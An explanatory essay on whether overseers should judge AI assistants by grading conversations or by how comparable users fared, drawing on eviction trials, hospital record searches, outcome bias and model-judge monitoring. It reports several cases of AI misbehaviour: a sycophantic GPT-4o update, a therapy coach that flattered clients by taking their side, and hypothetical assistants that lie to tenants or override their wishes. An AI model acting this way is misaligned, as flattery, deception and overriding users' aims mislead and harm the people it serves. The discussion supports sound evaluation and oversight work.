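# Judging AI Help by What Happened to Similar Users

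## Two ways to tell whether AI help helped

AI assistants are programs built on large language models that answer questions, draft documents and carry out tasks in conversation. People bring them medical worries, homework, debts and legal disputes. The companies that build these assistants need to know whether the help does any good, as do the courts, hospitals and regulators that decide whether to allow them. AI developers mostly examine the conversation, while researchers in medicine and social policy have long followed people up afterwards to see how they fared.

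A hypothetical tenant who is two months behind on rent receives an eviction letter and asks an AI assistant how to answer it. The assistant explains the letter, gives the deadline, drafts a response and suggests a local advice service. The reply reads well, but the tenant closes the window and nobody at the company that runs the assistant learns how the dispute ended.

Real cases of this kind are now common. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people in the United Kingdom that the legal charity JUSTICE ran with a university research group in the winter of 2025–26. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (about one in six) had used a chatbot for help with it. Seventy-seven of them shared their conversations, in which evictions, deposits and rent disputes often came up. The charity left it to later research to examine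 how good the replies were, whether people acted on them and what happened next.

An overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for the assistant's conduct, can check the help in two ways. The first is to grade the transcript, the written record of a single conversation or work session. The evaluator may be the tenant, a hired rater, a housing lawyer or a model judge, which is another AI model instructed to grade transcripts against stated criteria. The second is to find comparable users, people who resemble the tenant in the respects that seem to matter and who received similar help, and look at their downstream outcomes: whether they kept their homes, and what they owed six months later. Forecasting researchers make a related distinction between an inside view, based on the details of the case, and an outside view, based on the record of similar cases.

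### Help as a difference

Both checks need a definition of help. Researchers in medicine and economics define it as the difference between what happened to a person and what would have happened to the same person without the help. What would have happened is called the counterfactual.

Let the outcome be 1 if the tenant still has the home six months after the letter and 0 if not. Y(1) is the tenant's outcome with the assistant's help, Y(0) is the same tenant's outcome without it, and the effect of the help is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, because the tenant either used the assistant or did not. Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, calls this the fundamental problem facing causal inference.

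The case of Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, shows how easy it is to overlook that the outcome without AI, Y(0), is unobserved. The Independent reported that White lost an eviction case with a court-appointed attorney, then used ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity for the appeal and got the eviction overturned, avoiding more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. According to Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See*, White said that winning would have been impossible without AI. That claim about Y(0) may well be true, but nobody saw the appeal White would have run alone.

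With a yes-or-no outcome there are only four kinds of tenant. The numbers below are invented.

| The tenant keeps the home | Y(1) | Y(0) | Effect | Tenants per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with or without help | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| only with help | 1 | 0 | +1 | 25 |
| only without help | 0 | 1 | −1 | 10 |
| in neither case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

If all hundred tenants get help, 65 keep their homes; if none do, 50 keep them. The average effect is 15 percentage points. Of the 65 who keep their homes with help, 40 would also keep them without it. The average also includes ten tenants who lose their homes because of the help. No file records which row a tenant belongs to, so someone who used the assistant and kept their home could come from either of the top two rows.

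Groups offer a way round this because the average of the individual differences equals the difference between two averages:

average effect = mean of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0)

The two means on the right can come from different people. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) sets out two requirements for this. One person's treatment must not affect another's outcome, which could fail here if a surge in contested cases slowed the court for everyone. The researcher must also know how people ended up in each group.

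People who choose to use chatbots for legal problems differ from others with legal problems. JUSTICE found that they were younger, more often male and more often employed. They used 3.7 sources of help on average, against 1.9 for everyone else, but fewer of them had consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). Using more sources might help them win more disputes, and consulting solicitors less often might make them lose more, whatever effect the chatbot had. National totals are even harder to interpret. County court claims in England and Wales rose 30% between the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and the end of 2025, but the courts were also recovering from the pandemic, so JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) rightly treats this as only a correlation.

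Random assignment removes the bias that can arise when people choose for themselves whether to use an assistant. If a coin toss decides which tenants get it, then, as Rubin explains, the two groups match on average in every prior characteristic, including unmeasured ones. The difference between the group means is then an unbiased estimate of the average effect. Chance can still produce a gap, and Athey and Imbens show how to test for that with data on 445 people from an American employment programme. People served by the programme later earned about $1,790 more on average than the rest. Randomly shuffling the labels "served" and "not served" many times produced a gap at least that large only 0.44% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. This method generally can't show how much the effect varies from person to person, because nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and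 without help.

Researchers have run such trials with lawyers helping tenants who faced eviction. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports that about two-thirds of tenants whom a Massachusetts legal aid office offered full representation kept their homes, against about one-third of those who got only a how-to session and help with forms. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012), by the same researchers, reports a sister trial in another Massachusetts court. The comparison group there could see a lawyer for the day, and the offer of full representation made no statistically significant difference. The comparison groups in both trials had some help available, and an AI trial would face the same choice of baseline. Only 6% of the chatbot users in the British survey had relied on AI alone, so "without the assistant" usually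 means with a search engine, a relative or an advice line.

The largest of these trials also shows how much an outcome can depend on things outside the conversation. Caspi and Rafkin (2024), in *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, offered lawyers at random to 307 tenants in Memphis and compared them with 833 others. In the comparison group, 61% had an eviction judgment against them within 180 days; having a lawyer cut that by 22.5 percentage points. After a public fund that paid overdue rent closed, the estimated reduction was 8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The lawyers' advice may have been equally sound in both periods, and an evaluator reading their notes could have graded it the same. An assistant whose users lost half their cases might seem to have failed, but if 61% of similar users lost without it, it might have helped many of them. Evaluators therefore need to follow up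 similar people who didn't get the help as well as those who did.

### Four meanings of a good answer

Someone who calls the reply to the tenant good may mean that the tenant liked it, that it was correct, that the tenant acted on it, or that it left the tenant better off. A reply can be good in any one of these senses without being good in the others.

In ordinary consumer use, how much people like a model does not closely track how often it is correct. Developers rank models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and the rankings change often. Yet the survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found users of the top three consumer platforms equally satisfied, within statistical error. The paper argues that once models are capable enough, users care more about style, price and interface than about further gains on tests. The leading models may also differ little on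 the questions those users ask.

Correct AI advice doesn't help a tenant who doesn't use it. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reports that in Los Angeles County in 2023, more than half of tenants in eviction cases never filed an answer with the court, and about a third of cases ended in default judgment, meaning the landlord won because the tenant did not respond. Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, have registered a randomised trial with tenants in that court. They list whether a tenant files an answer and whether the court issues an eviction order as separate outcomes, so they could find that more tenants file answers without any fall in eviction orders.

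Acting on information can even do harm. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) summarises research on a website that let Arizona tenants look up their case, explore defences and fill in court forms automatically. The website did not improve court attendance or case results. Hispanic tenants who received it became more likely to face an order removing them from their home, and tenants of corporate landlords became less likely to see the landlord drop the case. The researchers suspect that some tenants did enough to provoke the landlord but not enough to win. This is a guess, and subgroup results are more likely to arise by chance than results for a whole sample. But the summary reports no legal error in the materials, so a reviewer checking only their accuracy could have passed them.

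The Memphis trial only partly separates whether tenants liked the help from whether it benefited them. After the rent fund had closed and the lawyers' measurable effect had mostly gone, Caspi and Rafkin asked tenants, with real money at stake, how much cash they would take in place of a lawyer. The average was $691, and 42% preferred the lawyer to $1,000, in a group with a monthly income of about $1,400. Satisfaction may therefore be a bad guide to whether people keep their homes. But 63% said they valued lawyers for reducing stress, which court judgments don't measure, so choosing an outcome to measure also means deciding what counts as being better off.

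### How ratings became the usual evidence

Researchers could score older language software, such as translation programs, against reference answers. An open conversation about an eviction letter has no reference answer, so developers asked people to rate the replies, and later trained models on those ratings. Human rating is slow and expensive. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) call it the gold standard for conversations of many turns, and they spent around $10,000 to have 107 online workers hold and rate 909 conversations with nine models. Having a language model rate conversations costs far less. Researchers check how closely the model's scores agree with human ones, and where the agreement is good enough, they use the model in place of human raters.

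Such a judge has only the conversation to go on. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025), researchers told one to rate a user's likely satisfaction from 1 to 5 "based ONLY on this transcript", considering among other things whether the user probably achieved the goal. *Testing the Testers* (2025), on customer service calls, includes a judge that must decide whether a conversation reached its "expected outcome", defined as a list of statements that should be true of the call itself. The human raters in that study were not the customers, but had to say how satisfied they would have been in the customer's place.

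Some evaluations now also replace real users with simulated ones. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests 20 assistants on simulated users and has results for 13,218 conversations. Few human studies could match that scale, but simulated users have no real-life outcomes to follow up. Dou and colleagues also built simulated users, but they recorded whether each of their human participants got the right answer to a maths problem. In about a third of the 34 pairs of people who worked on the same problem with the same assistant, one person got it right and the other did not. Their conversations also differed, so a careful reader might have predicted the different results, but a score for the assistant alone would not have shown them.

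### What the verdict is for

People can use judgments of an assistant's help to decide whether to release a system, to monitor one already in use, or to reward a model during training. Evidence that suits one purpose may not suit another.

Before release, the overseer wants to know whether the assistant would do more good than harm across the people likely to use it. A randomised trial answers that directly, but the Memphis researchers followed each case for 180 days, and few developers hold a model back that long. After release, the overseer can use outcomes as they accumulate to look for groups of users who are doing worse than they should. The overseer also needs to catch a dangerous reply on the day the assistant gives it, when only the transcript is available. Training is the most demanding use, because the developer must quickly score a very large number of conversations. Training also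 adjusts the model towards whatever scores highly, so an error in the scoring becomes part of the model's behaviour.

### The question

Should an overseer judge an AI assistant's help more by the quality of the conversation or by how comparable people fared after similar help?

There are three positions on how to judge whether AI help worked. The outcomes position relies mainly on what happened to similar users. No single author or laboratory appears to have proposed all of it, but its parts can be found in research on forecasting, recommender systems, medicine and trials of AI tools. The conversation position holds that a competent evaluator with the transcript knows things about this tenant and this reply that no group record contains, and knows them in time to act. On the combined position, the overseer starts from the group's results and adjusts for what the conversation reveals, but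 how large an adjustment the transcript can justify remains open.

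## The case for going by similar users' outcomes

The tenant with the eviction letter wants to keep the home, and a well-written reply is worth little if it makes that no more likely. This is the starting point of the argument for judging AI help by outcomes. Its parts come from separate fields, but as a whole it runs like this:

1. Help consists in its effects on the person helped.
2. Most of those effects come after the conversation, so an evaluator who grades a transcript has to forecast them.
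3. Such forecasts are poor, and the text under judgement can sway them.
4. The recorded outcomes of comparable users give better forecasts.
5. An overseer should therefore rely mainly on those outcomes.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training AI models, starts from the view that a reply's helpfulness lies in its real-world consequences, which depend on what users decide to do after reading it. No experiment could prove this view, because it is about what matters. Someone who thinks an assistant owes its users honesty, even when a lie would serve them better, will not fully accept it. A supporter can reply that honesty is a limit on how an assistant may help, and that an overseer can enforce this limit separately.

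Evaluators have to forecast the result of AI help when that result comes later. With evictions, debts and illnesses, it depends on what the user, the landlord or the court does next, or on how the illness progresses. Some help needs no forecast. If a user wants a letter translated, a bilingual evaluator can check the translation as soon as it is finished.

The main argument against relying on transcripts is that evaluators forecast badly. They can't see whether the tenant will file the papers, and people who judge a single case tend to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar cases turn out that way. A confident reply can also make success seem more likely than it is. Liang and colleagues found that, in simulated shopping conversations, training a model on immediate ratings made buyers more satisfied but left them worse off. Grading more conversations would not correct an error that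 evaluators share, such as overrating confident prose. The direct way to test evaluators' forecasts is to grade conversations and then follow up with the users. If the grades predicted outcomes well, an overseer would have little reason to wait months for the outcomes themselves.

Some experimental evidence suggests that other people's outcomes give better forecasts. In a speed-dating study described in the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?*, women predicted their enjoyment of a date more accurately from one other woman's rating of the man than from his profile and photograph, though they expected the opposite. Recommender systems use a similar idea, collaborative filtering, to predict one person's response from those of people with similar records. How well this works for judging AI help depends on whether the overseer can tell which users are comparable.

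Even so, knowing how a user's situation will probably turn out is not enough to judge the effect of the help, which also depends on what would have happened without it. The statistician Frank Harrell makes this point about medical records in *EHRs and RCTs* (2017). He argues that patients can learn from good predictions what to expect under usual care, but not which treatment to choose. Outcome records therefore support the argument's conclusion only if they include a comparison group.

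### A working system

An overseer could turn the argument into a routine of six steps. The tenant's case shows how they fit together, again with invented numbers.

The first step is to define the kind of help, because the verdict will apply to all conversations of that kind, not to a single reply. In this example, a tenant with an eviction letter for unpaid rent asks how to respond, and a particular version of the assistant explains the letter and drafts an answer. The definition specifies the version because an update could change the help. It has to be narrow enough to avoid mixing good help with bad, but broad enough to include enough tenants to study.

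Next, the overseer chooses the outcome and the follow-up date before anyone sees results. The outcome is whether the tenant still has the home six months after the letter. If the choice were left until later, the developer could look through rent arrears, court attendance and satisfaction and pick whichever made the assistant look best.

The third step is to form groups of comparable users. The overseer separates tenants of individual landlords from tenants of companies, guessing that companies are quicker to hire lawyers. The overseer has to choose these groups in advance too, since anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find a difference by chance.

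The fourth step is to set up a comparison group. Two thousand tenants agree to take part, and a computer randomly gives half of them the assistant and the other half a standard page with the filing deadline and the phone number of a local advice service. The trial measures how much more the assistant helps than the page does. If random assignment is impossible, the overseer can match users with similar people who didn't use the assistant, but matching can balance only recorded characteristics.

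Six months later the overseer estimates the average effect and its uncertainty. If p₁ is the share of the assistant's users who kept their homes, p₀ the share in the comparison group, and n₁ and n₀ the sizes of the two groups, the usual 95% interval is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

The last step is to apply a decision rule, also fixed beforehand. The overseer keeps the help if the whole interval is above zero and withdraws it if the whole interval is below zero. If the interval includes zero, the developer changes the help and tests it again.

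| Tenants of | Kept home with the assistant | Kept home with the standard page | Difference in points (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| individual landlords | 372 of 600 (62%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | +12 (+6.4 to +17.6) | keep |
| companies | 188 of 400 (47%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | −3 (−9.9 to +3.9) | change |
| either | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | +6 (+1.6 to +10.4) | keep |

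An overseer who looked only at the bottom row would approve the assistant for everyone, although there is no sign that it helps the two-fifths of tenants who rent from companies. The two groups differ by 15 points, with a margin of about 9 either way, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The result for company tenants is consistent with anything from a small benefit to serious harm. A cautious overseer might give these tenants the standard page until the developer has a better version. Halving the uncertainty would require testing four times as many tenants.

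The table doesn't show why company tenants did no better, so the overseer needs the transcripts to find out. Reading a few dozen conversations with tenants who lost might show that the assistant kept recommending a defence that company lawyers easily defeat. Supporters of going by outcomes can agree that transcripts are useful, and often indispensable, for finding causes, while denying that they can settle whether the help worked. An explanation found by reading is still a guess, so the developer would fix the suspected fault and put the new version through the same trial.

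### The green button in medicine

The closest existing practice is in hospitals, where doctors have looked up the records of similar patients before choosing a treatment. An overseer would also rely on what happened to comparable people, but would use it to judge an adviser rather than to decide how to treat the next patient.

The best-known case began at a Stanford children's hospital in early 2010. A 13-year-old girl arrived with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body, and severe inflammation of the kidneys and pancreas. Her doctors feared a blood clot, but drugs that prevent clots can cause dangerous bleeding. *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era* (Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland, 2011) reports that the doctors found no relevant studies and that a survey of colleagues produced no consensus. According to Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford (2011), the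 colleagues thought an anti-clotting drug was probably unnecessary but had little evidence for that view.

Jennifer Frankovich, a rheumatologist, searched the electronic records of 98 children with lupus whom the hospital had treated since 2004. Ten had developed clots, including seven of the 23 with lasting heavy protein loss through the kidneys and five of the eight with pancreatitis. The girl had both conditions. The estimated risk of a clot was about 15 times as high with the kidney problem as without it, and 12 times as high with pancreatitis. Because so few children had clots, the true increase with the kidney problem could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 96 times. The search took under four hours, and the girl received the drug within a day of admission. She had no clot and no complications from the treatment.

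Frankovich and colleagues admitted that "we may never really know" whether they had made the right decision. Three of the eight children with pancreatitis had no clot either, so the girl might have avoided one without the drug. The doctors had counted clots among children with different risk factors, but had not compared children who received the drug with children who did not. This gave them a base rate, and they had to judge the drug's effect from other knowledge. In the records, children with a third feature of the girl's illness, a type of antibody associated with clotting, showed no extra risk. But the hospital routinely gave these children aspirin, which reduces clotting, so the treatment may have hidden the risk.

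Longhurst, Harrington and Shah (2014), in *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data*, proposed building such searches into health-record software. A doctor with no good trial to go on would press the button and see evidence from the records of past patients. The requests would also show which questions most deserved a randomised trial, and hospitals could run those trials as part of ordinary care. They warned that American health privacy rules might need revision to allow this.

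By then the hospital had stopped the practice. *Big Data Not A Cure-All In Medicine* (Standen, 2015), a radio report, quoted Frankovich as saying, "We're actually not doing this anymore." The hospital worried that a doctor might choose the wrong search terms, that the search engine might have bugs, or that the records might contain errors. Frankovich agreed that the risk was too great without a safer system. These worries concern the quality of the search, and an AI company would face much the same ones if it tried to group its users by what they had typed.

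A later version of the idea was a consultation service, with people in place of the button. Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019) argued in *It is time to learn from patients like mine* that health records were too incomplete, and the statistics too delicate, for doctors to use an automatic tool unaided. Callahan, Gombar and colleagues (2021) describe the service in *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service*. From 2017 to 2019, a team of four at Stanford took questions from doctors. A clinician on the team first specified the population, treatment, alternative, outcome and timeframe, nearly the same choices as in the tenant example. A data specialist then found suitable patients among 3.1 million Stanford records or in larger insurance databases. To compare treatments, a data scientist matched patients who had received one with similar patients who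 had received the other. One method used a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with a given medical history would get the treatment. The team gave the doctor a written report and discussed it with them.

The team completed 83 of the first 100 requests, typically within five days and at an estimated cost of about $550 each. Most of the reports described what had happened to similar patients, and only 35 compared treatments. Ten led doctors to say they would change patients' care, 52 guided further research and 27 had no clear result. One of the ten, an analysis of about 16,000 results of a blood test for infection, changed hospital policy. The hospital stopped using the test to decide whether to order a blood culture when doctors were considering ending antibiotics. An overseer's decision about an AI assistant would also be a policy, since it would apply to all later users.

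Callahan and colleagues also tested their method on pairs of drugs and medical events that reference lists classed as unrelated. It wrongly reported a link in 27 of 137 pairs (20%) from one list and 7 of 42 (17%) from another. At the threshold they used, chance alone should have produced a false link in about 5% of pairs, so matching had probably left real differences between the patients. When they repeated the treatment comparisons in other databases, 68% to 74% of the results agreed. They point out that randomised trials agree with one another at similar rates, but a doctor relying on a single report could still easily be misled.

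Harrell's objection helps explain the false alarms. Doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect how patients fare, and records often omit those reasons. Adding patients does not remove the resulting bias. In Harrell's worked example, researchers use records to compare two blood-pressure drugs, and an unrecorded factor biases the estimated difference by 2 units. With m patients in each group, the expected squared error is 128/m + 4 for the records and 128/m for a randomised trial. A trial with 32 patients in each group therefore has an expected squared error of 4, which the records could approach only with unlimited patients. Harrell assumed the size of the bias. If it were 1 unit, the trial would need 256 patients in total, rather than 64, to match unlimited records.

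Harrell's criticism is a strong argument against relying on matched records, but not against judging by outcomes, because a randomised trial measures outcomes too. An AI company can also run such a trial more easily than a hospital can, since its software can automatically assign people to different versions of the assistant. Harrell's criticism would fully apply to a company that only compared its users with similar non-users.

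By 2026 the green button had become a commercial product. Atropos Health, which grew out of the Stanford work in 2020, sells software that gives doctors evidence from similar patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Atropos Health launches agentic AI for clinical evidence at Stanford Health Care* (2025) describes the software as reading a patient's record and producing this evidence before the doctor asks a question. The company's chief executive said a new study takes about 20 seconds. Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, announced plans for a similar tool in *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022). Epic's page on its Cosmos database now lists a feature that shows doctors how similar patients responded to the treatments they are considering. These tools are much closer to the original button than to the slow, expert-run service that Gombar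 and colleagues thought necessary.

It is less clear whether patients fare better when their doctors have such evidence. Callahan and colleagues called for studies at several hospitals to find out. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that Stanford's pilot of Atropos's software would look at doctors' satisfaction, the time they saved and whether the evidence influenced their treatment decisions.

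## The case for judging the conversation itself

If an overseer waits six months to learn how tenants fared while the assistant stays in use, thousands more may receive the same bad advice. A housing lawyer reading a transcript can spot a wrong filing deadline right away. Supporters of judging the conversation also argue that outcomes are a noisy test of advice, and that an assistant can wrong people who end up doing well.

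Speed mattered in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and urge them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account, says that automated tests looked good and that the few users who tried the update in advance liked it. Some expert testers who had talked with the model felt that it was "slightly off", but the company overruled them and finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear, and on Monday staff began restoring the old version. No study of users' later lives could have found the problem that fast. However, the advance trial had measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, so the testers did better than approval figures but weren't compared with downstream outcomes. It is also unknown how often testers have had similar doubts about updates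 that turned out fine.

Supporters of going by outcomes already accept that transcripts help to find causes. Without a transcript, it can be impossible to tell whether the assistant was at fault. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet, consulted ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with bromide and poisoned himself. He reported that ChatGPT had told him bromide could take chloride's place, but his doctors never saw the conversation. They write in their case report, which the AI Incident Database carries, that they will never know for certain what he read. ChatGPT may have recommended eating bromide, or it may have answered a chemistry question and he misapplied the answer. The developer would urgently need to fix the problem if ChatGPT recommended eating bromide, but might find little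 to fix if he misapplied an answer about chemistry.

Hospitals have the same difficulty when they track only outcomes. *Developing process measures in value-based healthcare*, a study of heart-valve care, suggests that such a hospital would probably not know why its patients were doing badly or where to improve. It recommends adding process measures, which record what staff did, but warns that a hospital that tracks only process could end up improving the wrong things.

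An average can also hide a single grave error. If an assistant advises 10,000 tenants well and tells one more to ignore a court date, the share who keep their homes changes by about a hundredth of a percentage point at most. Detecting errors that rare from outcome records would take an enormous sample, but a lawyer could find this one by reading the transcript, provided that somebody selects it for review.

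New kinds of use have no past users to follow up. When a developer first lets an assistant file court papers by itself, the overseer can borrow results from an older service or try the assistant on invented cases. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, tests its AI coach before release. For example, testers check whether the coach notices when a simulated client asking for help with anxiety gradually reveals taking more than the prescribed dose of a medicine.

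### Wrongs that outcomes miss

Suppose the assistant falsely tells tenants that their landlord has just lost an identical case. The lie gives them the courage to file an answer, and more of them keep their homes. A study that measured only how many tenants kept their homes would count this as a success, but many people would say the assistant had wronged every tenant it lied to. Someone who checks the transcript against the court record can catch the lie however the tenants' cases turn out. People who favor judging assistants by outcomes, but also require them to be honest whatever the outcome, therefore need someone to read the transcripts too.

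An assistant can also override what the user wants. A tenant may prefer to leave quietly with a good reference, but the assistant pushes them to fight in court, and they win. The overseer would record that as a success. A better outcome measure, such as whether tenants got what they had wanted, would correct this, but the overseer would first have to learn each tenant's aim, which tenants often state in the conversation.

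Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, grade models on such matters in simulated conversations. In one, a user weighs a secure but stagnant job against an offer in another city. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra begins with a framework for comparing the two. The user grows frustrated and demands a definite answer, and the model replies, "Turn down this offer." When the user objects to the change, the model admits it was too certain and returns to the trade-offs. An evaluator who read only the last reply would miss the failure.

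It is disputable whether this was a failure, since the user had asked for a verdict and respecting an adult's aims arguably includes giving a straight answer to a direct question. Other criteria in the benchmark depend more on predicted effects than on duty. In another conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 writes a student's whole essay, and the researchers object that this replaces the student's own reasoning. If they mean that the student will learn less, a later exam could test that. The argument from duty is strongest for lies and manipulation, which wrong the user even if they cause no measurable harm.

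### Good advice and bad luck

A tenant can get sound advice, file the right papers on time, and still lose because the judge believes the landlord. People judging a decision find it hard to set aside how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. His doctor chose a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor made the same choice on the same facts. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven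 said no, but those seven had also shown the bias.

In another of their experiments, people rewarded luck over better reasoning. Participants imagined that a fellow student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the student drew a red card. The student drew from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to one that was half red. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the first deck has few red cards. Yet when both draws lost, only 3 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them, and 12 became less willing. When both draws won, 13 of 29 became more willing and one became less willing.

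In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike the students, most of them thought the outcome should count, so some may have understood a "correct" decision as one that worked. But the bias also appeared among the 44 who leaned towards thinking the outcome should not count.

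This is a reason to hide the ending from anyone who grades a transcript. It is a weaker objection to outcome statistics, because people who favor those statistics don't judge advice by one case. In the invented trial of the tenant assistant, 62% of tenants of individual landlords kept their homes with its help and 50% without it. Suppose an overseer thinks such a tenant's advice was equally likely to be as good as the assistant's or no better than none. If the overseer then learns that the tenant lost the home, the chance that the advice was good falls only from 50% to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.50), or 43%.

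Luck averages out over many users. If tenants' results are independent, the typical chance error in a 62% success rate is about 5 percentage points for 100 tenants and half a point for 10,000. Baron and Hershey accept that people can learn about probabilities from outcomes over "a sequence of similar decisions".

The calculation fails when the same event affects many users at once, as when the Memphis rent fund closed. If σ is the spread of individual outcomes and ρ is the correlation between any two users' outcomes, then

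variance of the average = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If a tenant is as likely to succeed as fail, σ is 0.5. A correlation of only 0.01 between tenants' outcomes then leaves a typical error of about 5 percentage points, no matter how many tenants the overseer follows. A comparison group that lives through the same events removes whatever affects both groups equally, but comparing this year's users with last year's doesn't, because the two groups live through different events.

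Larger numbers also don't remove bias, as Harrell's example showed. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) lists chance as only one of four possible reasons why two providers' results differ. The others are the mix of patients, the way staff collected the data and the quality of care. The review *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* adds that outcomes become less informative, and process measures more useful, as the focus narrows from a whole health system to one hospital or doctor. A popular assistant may have as many users as a health system has patients, but far fewer of them will have the same kind of dispute in the same court.

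Large differences in quality can also produce only small differences in outcomes. *Assessing the quality of care*, an editorial in a medical journal, describes how the researchers Mant and Hicks compared two fictional hospitals that differed in their use of established heart-attack treatments. Even under ideal conditions, quite wide variations in care made little difference to death rates. A fall of one percentage point in the death rate still matters a great deal to patients, but it takes a very large study to detect. When good trials have already shown that a treatment works, checking whether doctors gave it is a more sensitive test of care than comparing death rates. An overseer of AI advice can check the advice in the same way only where somebody has already shown which kinds of advice work.

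### Reviewing 350,000 coaching conversations

Over ten months, Grow Therapy's clients had 352,649 conversations with the AI coach they use between therapy sessions. The company decided against having clinicians read them all. Scult and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour, so a clinician reading hundreds of mostly harmless transcripts could easily miss a dangerous one.

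The company uses three layers of oversight instead. The first is design and testing before release, when psychologists write the coach's instructions and set its limits. During each conversation, a second AI model checks the client's messages for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If the risk seems serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist. Afterwards, a model judge scores every conversation, and clinicians read a selection weighted towards safety alerts, low scores and unusually long exchanges. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations to look for problems the judge missed.

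Clinicians found that when clients described quarrels, the coach flattered them by accepting their account of the other person and taking their side, when it should have helped them consider their own part. The team traced this partly to the coach's memory, because the model adopted the client's view more when it had more of the client's earlier messages. Engineers gave the model less of this history, and later evaluation showed less flattery. Following up with clients might eventually have revealed strained friendships, but it would not have identified the memory setting as a cause. The clinicians also noticed that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and the company adjusted the model's thresholds.

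Clinicians found poor conversations about four times as often among those the judge flagged as among those it didn't. The flags therefore help clinicians choose which conversations to review, but the judge may still miss most of the poor ones. Scult and colleagues do not report what share of conversations it flagged. If it flagged 5%, about 83% of the poor conversations would go unflagged. At the same fourfold ratio, it would have to flag a fifth of all conversations to catch half of the poor ones.

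The company's evidence of benefit also comes from the conversations themselves. By the end, clients' language had become more positive in 61.9% of them, and clients expressed more motivation in 64.9%. A flattering coach might do well on both measures. The paper gives no results for clients' later mental health, and all five authors have ties to the company, three as employees.

### Agreement between judges

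ImpactBench scrutinises models in the same way before real people are involved. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues drew 809 metrics from 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks. Each metric describes one behaviour that a reader could observe in a transcript. Of these behaviours, 460 are desirable, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 are undesirable, such as claiming to understand the user better than other people do. For each metric, an AI model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model played the user for up to six turns and tried to make the assistant fail. Testing ten assistants this way produced 48,540 conversations.

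The model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each transcript with the metric's definition and decided whether the behaviour was present. The researchers did not tell it whether the behaviour counted as good or bad. The assistants showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. On legal questions, the figures were 75.5% and 52.8%. The assistants were good at pointing out deadlines, but often gave legal advice that counted as inappropriate under the benchmark. The tests deliberately put the assistants under pressure, so these figures do not estimate how often the assistants fail in ordinary use.

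The researchers checked the judge in several ways.

| Comparison | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and in-house experts | 87 judgments | experts agreed with 70, disagreed with 6 and were unsure about 11 |
| Three runs of the same judge | 240 pairs of a conversation and a metric | 88.3% average agreement; Fleiss' kappa 0.731 |
| Judge and the majority of outside experts | sampled conversations | 83.3% agreement; Cohen's kappa 0.667 |
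| Outside experts and one another | four metrics | 44.4% to 73.3% agreement, depending on the metric |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

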